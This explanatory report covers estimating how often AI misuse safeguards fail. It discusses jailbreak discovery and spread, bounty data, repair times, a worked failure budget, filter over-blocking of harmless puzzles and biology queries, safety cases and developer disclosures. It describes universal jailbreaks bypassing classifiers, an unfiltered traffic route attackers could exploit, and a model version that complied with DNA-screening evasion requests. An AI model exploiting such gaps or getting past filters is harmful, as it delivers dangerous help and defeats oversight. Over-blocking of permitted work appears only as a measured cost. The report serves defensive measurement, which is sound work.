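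Good-Turing estimates can also be wrong when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Marcel Böhme and colleagues studied this problem in fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to find bugs. Good-Turing suits the simplest fuzzers, which generate inputs at random. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and build on it, so they get better at finding new things as they run. In a 2021 paper, Böhme and colleagues showed that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because they average over a period when the search was less effective than it is now. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level could need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far. Human attackers also build on partial successes, and they read about each other's,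 so a Good-Turing estimate from last year's attacks may underestimate the risk from current attackers.

Bounty rules can also distort the data. Anthropic pays for novel jailbreaks, so participants have little reason to submit a second example of a known type. If every type appears once in the records, f₁ equals n and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next find is new, regardless of the true probability. Repairs have a similar effect, since a type can't turn up again after the developer has fixed it. To use these estimators, a developer would have to keep the filter unchanged throughout the test and log every success, including duplicates. Anthropic monitors the dedicated model access that its bounty participants use, so it could collect such a log. Even then, one person might sort the same attacks into 12 types and another into 30, which would change the estimates.

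Anthropic observes in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that many of the universal jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing those weaknesses may also block some jailbreaks that nobody has found. We would expect this overlap if there were only a few underlying weaknesses. But red-teamers who read the same forums and work on the same eight questions would also produce overlapping attacks, even if many other weaknesses existed.

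Anthropic also trains its classifiers on what bounty participants send. The filter therefore improves especially against their styles of attack, and further tests by the same people will overstate its strength against other attackers. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this in one comparison of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges by including only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been in the training data.

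### When a method spreads

Attackers can copy a jailbreak in seconds, even if it took days to find. The failures they cause therefore come in bursts, with few before a method becomes public and many afterwards.

Suppose a service normally has five failures a day. Then someone publishes a way to bypass the filter, one person uses it on the first day, and the number of uses doubles every day until the developer fixes the filter. There are 31 extra failures if the fix takes five days, 1,023 if it takes ten, and 32,767 if it takes 15. In the last case, the service averages about 95 failures a day over the year, although it had only five a day on 350 days. An operator who measured only a month outside the burst would underestimate the yearly average by a factor of 19.

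Real growth would slow as fewer interested people remained, but the example shows why repair time matters so much. It also suggests tracking two numbers, how many methods become public and how many times people use each one, on average, before the developer fixes it. Their product is the expected number of failures from public methods. Red-teaming gives a developer some information about the first number. The second depends on how many people want the harmful answers, how easily the method spreads and how quickly the developer responds.

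Jailbreak methods also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it lasts through long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The rate per thousand queries reflects only the first of these.

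An incident in June 2026 showed that such judgments can have large consequences. Within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and did not fix it immediately. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. According to CNAS, the severity of the problem was still in dispute at the end of the month. The definition of harmful use was also unusually broad. According to Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework*, the company expected to block some actions that security professionals carry out every day, because it could not yet limit those actions to known good actors.

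### One day in five to ten

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons questions would exist on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The forecast accounts for both the discovery of jailbreaks and their repair.

A simple model connects this figure to repair time. Suppose methods become public at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each one works for τ days on average before a fix. The share of days on which at least one method works is then

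1 − exp(−λτ)

If a new method appears every 50 days and fixes take five days, λτ is 0.1 and the share is 9.5%, or about one day in ten. If fixes take 15 days, the share rises to 26%. A developer can therefore miss such a forecast even if people find jailbreaks at the same rate.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its threat-intelligence vendors had found none in private spaces either, though the company admitted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. Bug bounty participants and outside red-teamers had found some privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of these, but said the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped, without giving repair times.

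Finding no public jailbreaks in nine months is consistent with the forecast, since zero days counts as "or less", but it is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. If the true figure were one day in ten, we would expect about 27 of the 270 days to be affected, but those days would come in spells. The chance of seeing no affected days is about 6% if spells last ten days and 39% if they last 30, because longer spells would be fewer for the same total. The clean record is therefore less informative if public methods take as long to fix as the private ones did.

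The forecast also covers only publicly known jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as those an ordinary internet search can find, so it leaves out methods that circulate among a few buyers. The company focuses on public methods because it expects someone building a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a method that stops working after a few days would be of limited use. It concedes that a single long session might be enough to produce a detailed plan, in which case a short-lived jailbreak would matter more.

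According to a footnote to the forecast, if the output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful queries as a result, Anthropic would consider the period similar to, but worse than, one with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare. On the contractor platforms, however, the filter was absent throughout the period covered by the February finding.

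## Combining the parts into one estimate

A service's failures come from ordinary users, from people who openly ask for harm, from attackers who adapt, and from answers that never reach the filter. No method in the previous sections covers all four, so an operator who wants a single residual failure rate has to estimate each part and add them up. The example below does this with invented numbers for an imaginary service that receives a billion queries a day. In it, "harmful" means seriously dangerous, such as usable help with a violent crime.

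### A billion queries a day

| Traffic | Queries a day | Harmful answers the model writes | Share that reach the user | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 999 million | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Plain harmful requests | 900,000 | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Adapted attacks, on most days | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| Adapted attacks, on one day in 20 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 80% | 40,000 |
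| Queries that bypass the filter | 100,000 | 6 | 100% | 6 |

On the 5% of days that are bad, attackers know a method that gets most harmful answers past the filter. Averaged over all days, attacks cause 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 2,475 failures a day. The last row covers 0.01% of all traffic, with the same mix of queries as the rest. The total is about 2,660 failures a day, or 2.7 per million queries, and attacks on bad days account for three-quarters of it.

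The long-run average of 2,660 failures a day comes from 19 days in 20 with about 690 failures each and one with about 40,200. If methods become public at random and each works for ten days on average, about one year in seven has no bad days. An operator who counted every failure in such a year would measure a daily average only a quarter of the long-run one.

### Where each number comes from

The operator can estimate the number of harmful requests by sampling real conversations, having a language model flag suspicious ones, and having people check the flags. Dividing the harmful requests into plain ones and adapted attacks takes some judgement, and the operator may mistake a well-disguised attack for an ordinary query.

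The model answers 1% of plain requests harmfully, a rate high enough to measure by sampling answers directly, as long as the test covers many wordings. Importance sampling is worth the extra work for requests that the model almost always refuses, and the weighted harmful answers it produces can also be used to test the filter.

The figure for ordinary queries is the hardest to support. It assumes that the model writes a harmful answer once in 10 million queries and that the filter misses 1% of those answers. Deployment simulation could estimate the first rate, but even showing that it is below one in 10 million would take 30 million simulated replies with no harmful ones, about 23 times as many as OpenAI's study used.

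Red-teaming provides the success rates for attacks, which apply only to attackers like the red-teamers. The share of bad days depends on how often attack methods become public and how long repairs take. The operator finds the share of traffic that bypasses the filter by comparing the number of answers generated with the number of verdicts returned.

Extreme value forecasts and ASR@N supply none of these inputs. The forecasts estimate elicitation probabilities for the worst query, but the total depends on the average. ASR@N counts a request once even if several attempts succeed, so it misses some of the successful attempts that the total includes.

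### Which inputs matter most

Suppose the operator has tested ordinary queries only by counting failures, and found none in three million queries. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then one in a million, or about 1,000 failures a day, which raises the total to 3,660. Ordinary queries' share of the estimated failures rises from 0.04% in the first calculation to 27%. The test could not rule out these extra 1,000 failures, but it did not show that they occur, so 3,660 is a cautious figure and not a better estimate.

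The next table changes one input at a time. The range for plain requests is the 95% interval from a test in which the filter misses 3 of 150 harmful answers. The ranges in the last four rows are guesses.

| Input | Range | Total failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of ordinary queries | 0 to one in a million | 2,660 to 3,660 |
| Miss rate on plain requests | 0.4% to 5.7% | 2,520 to 3,000 |
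| Miss rate on attacks, most days | 0.5% to 5% | 2,420 to 4,560 |
| Traffic that bypasses the filter | 0.01% to 1% | 2,660 to 3,220 |
| Share of bad days | None to one in five | 690 to 8,590 |
| Attack queries on a bad day | 100,000 to one million | 2,660 to 20,700 |

Bad days account for most of both the mean and the uncertainty. The first calculation assumed that the number of attacks stays the same when a method becomes public. That is optimistic, because publication attracts people who would not have found the method themselves. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average miss rate would underestimate the number of missed attacks, because both rise on the same days.

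The operator can narrow the range for ordinary queries by testing more of them. Thirty million test queries without a failure would lower the bound to 100 failures a day. No comparable test exists for the share of bad days next year. If an operator considers one bad day in 100 and one in five equally likely, the expected total is about 4,830. This is well above the 2,660 for one bad day in 20, because moving from one in 20 to one in five adds more failures than moving to one in 100 removes.

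The calculation also helps compare improvements. Halving the filter's miss rates on plain requests and on the attacks seen on most days would prevent about 330 failures a day, while repairing public methods a quarter faster would prevent about 490.

The ranking of the rows depends on two assumptions. The first is that attackers don't know about the unfiltered route. That route carries 100,000 queries a day, as many as the attackers send, and if they moved all their queries to it, they would cause 50,000 failures a day. The second is that harm excludes harassment. If harm included harassment at the rate OpenAI forecast, a filter that missed 1% of the 86,000 daily violations would let through 860, more than the number of failures that all the plain requests in the example cause.

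### What a lower threshold costs

An operator can prevent failures by lowering the filter's threshold, but the filter will then block more harmless answers. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless answers, or 500,000 a day. On most days it also blocks about 58,000 harmful ones, so only about one block in ten is correct. If a lower threshold halved the two miss rates and doubled the wrong blocks, the filter would block another 500,000 harmless answers to prevent 330 failures, or about 1,500 for each failure prevented.

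Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Let H be the cost of releasing a harmful answer, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and p the probability that an answer with a given score is harmful. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the filter should block any answer with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The lower threshold in the example is not worth using at that ratio, but it would be if a failure were a million times as bad as a wrong block.

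Anthropic applied similar reasoning to biology when it launched Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic and dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. When the filter fires, a less capable model answers instead, which lowers B and justifies a lower threshold.

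In August 2026 Anthropic released a revised filter. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new filter still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier transfers was unnecessary.

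A filter can block less because it distinguishes harmful from harmless text better, because its threshold is higher, or both. Raising the threshold alone also lets more harmful text through. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling the two apart and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (research with both good and dangerous uses). But the announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change let more harmful answers through. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra replies more safely to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, but that result concerns the model's own behaviour on selected difficult requests.

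### Who pays for wrong blocks

An average rate of wrong blocks can hide a much higher rate for a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from second to 94th.

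Blocking a query does less harm if a weaker model answers it instead. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lost.

Filters can also block text unrelated to any dangerous subject. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model answered 14, and one attempt failed for technical reasons. Filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 puzzles, Opus 5 on 176 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on none. Opus 5's filter blocked all 120 puzzles in formal notation but let many of the prose versions through, so a text's style seems to matter as well as its subject.

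In the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. This claim and Eisner's results can both be true. One program generated all the puzzles from 120 underlying problems, so they resemble the shared-template prompts in the third section, and the 585 blocks may reflect a single mistake by the filter. If such puzzles made up one query in a million, the filter would wrongly block 975 of them a day, which would barely change a total of 500,000. Anthropic also widened the safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable in that field, but Eisner's results don't show which filter blocked the puzzles.

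### Why failures are not a measure of harm

The total of 2,660 gives every failure the same weight, whether the answer repeats what a library book contains or solves the last problem in a dangerous project. A severity-weighted total multiplies the failures of each kind by the average harm that one of them does:

expected harm = Σ (number of failures of kind i) × (average harm per failure of kind i)

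Weighting failures by harm can reverse the ranking of attacks and plain requests. Most people who copy a published jailbreak may only be curious, while some who ask plainly for help with a crime intend to commit it. If a failure on a plain request does 20 times as much harm on average as a failure from an attack, the 180 failures on plain requests count as much as 3,600 failures from attacks, more than the 2,475 that attacks cause.

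Even a weighted sum treats each answer separately. Building a weapon might take dozens of answers, in which case 50 failures for one determined person are far worse than one failure each for 50 people. An answer also adds little harm if the user could easily have found it elsewhere. For such threats, it makes more sense to count people's attempts to cause harm and estimate how much the service raises their chance of success.

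### From red-team hours to expected damage

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The example concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

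The developer first measures how much time the safeguards cost an attacker.

1. Experts write a set of requests that someone pursuing the harmful goal would need to make.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards) and records the time spent.
3. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts, since that would interrupt the test. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured.
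4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), for the time it takes to get past the safeguards on r requests.

The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Safeguards make each stage take longer. If someone can use Q answers a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, so

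p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In an invented example, of 100 people a year, 80 give up after 30 days and 20 after 90. If they lose one day to the safeguards for every day of useful work, 30 days produce as much progress as 15 days without safeguards, and 90 days as much as 45.

| Situation | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance in 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.14 |
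| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 4% | 1.20 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |

The assistant adds 1.06 successes a year without safeguards and 0.14 with them. If each success does $100 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added damage from $106 million to $14 million a year. The developer compares the second figure with a limit set in advance. (In their formula for the risk with no assistant, Clymer and colleagues print the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, presumably by mistake. With that curve, a safeguarded assistant could never appear to add any risk.)

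The safety case uses the lower bound from red-teaming as a cautious estimate for novices. It assumes that red-teamers are more skilled than novices, at least as well equipped, and strongly motivated, so a novice would need at least as much time. But a novice can copy an expert's method, so the developer keeps testing after release and lets red-teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

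### Bad days in the safety case

Bad days matter less here than in the count of failures. Someone working for 90 days would encounter four or five on average. Each bad day saves half a day, so the person would gain about two days of progress on top of 45.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a worse case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless and remains available. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attempts take time to succeed. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would stay below the limit. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, so a real developer would have to repeat the simulation with estimates for its own threat.

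The result also depends on attackers needing a steady number of answers each day and gaining nothing from extra ones. This would not be true of someone who collected everything useful in one long session. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and that their case is hard to make for threats that need few requests or develop within days. They propose choosing inputs that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

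Another premise is that the safeguards stay in place. The evidence in the example is the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. But on Anthropic's contractor platforms, an internal setting had turned the filter off. A safety case therefore needs evidence of coverage as well as red-team results.

### What developers publish

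Developers' reports on their late-2026 models contain several figures about safeguards, but few of them fit into the estimate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, its new classifier blocked the jailbreak that had led to the US restrictions "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one known jailbreak, so it cannot be used as a miss rate for other attacks.

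Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. To turn this into a bound, a reader would need to know how many people searched, for how long and with what access.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. An estimate for the whole model therefore needs a separate row for Mythos users, as it does for other exempt users.

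Developers also publish capability results, which a safety case needs for its success curves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a biology exercise from the system card. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the teams saved time on plans that probably would not have worked.

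SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains the clearest published test of separate layers. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's model with and without its biological classifiers. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version about a week later that refused 100%. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused 100%.

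A test of the whole pipeline would have given the same perfect result before and after the repair, so it would have missed the near-total loss of one layer. If the model answered 97.9% of plain harmful requests instead of 1%, and the filter still missed 2%, the estimated failures from those requests would rise from 180 to about 17,600 a day. SecureBio points out that jailbreaks can bypass classifiers and that developers may turn classifiers off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals still matter.

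None of these figures gives the filter's miss rate on harmful answers the model writes in real traffic, the share of traffic the filter checks, or the usual time between a jailbreak becoming public and the developer fixing it. A developer could publish all three, with sample sizes, without revealing how any attack works. Outsiders could then replace most of the invented numbers in the example, though they would still have to guess how many people will attack the service next year.
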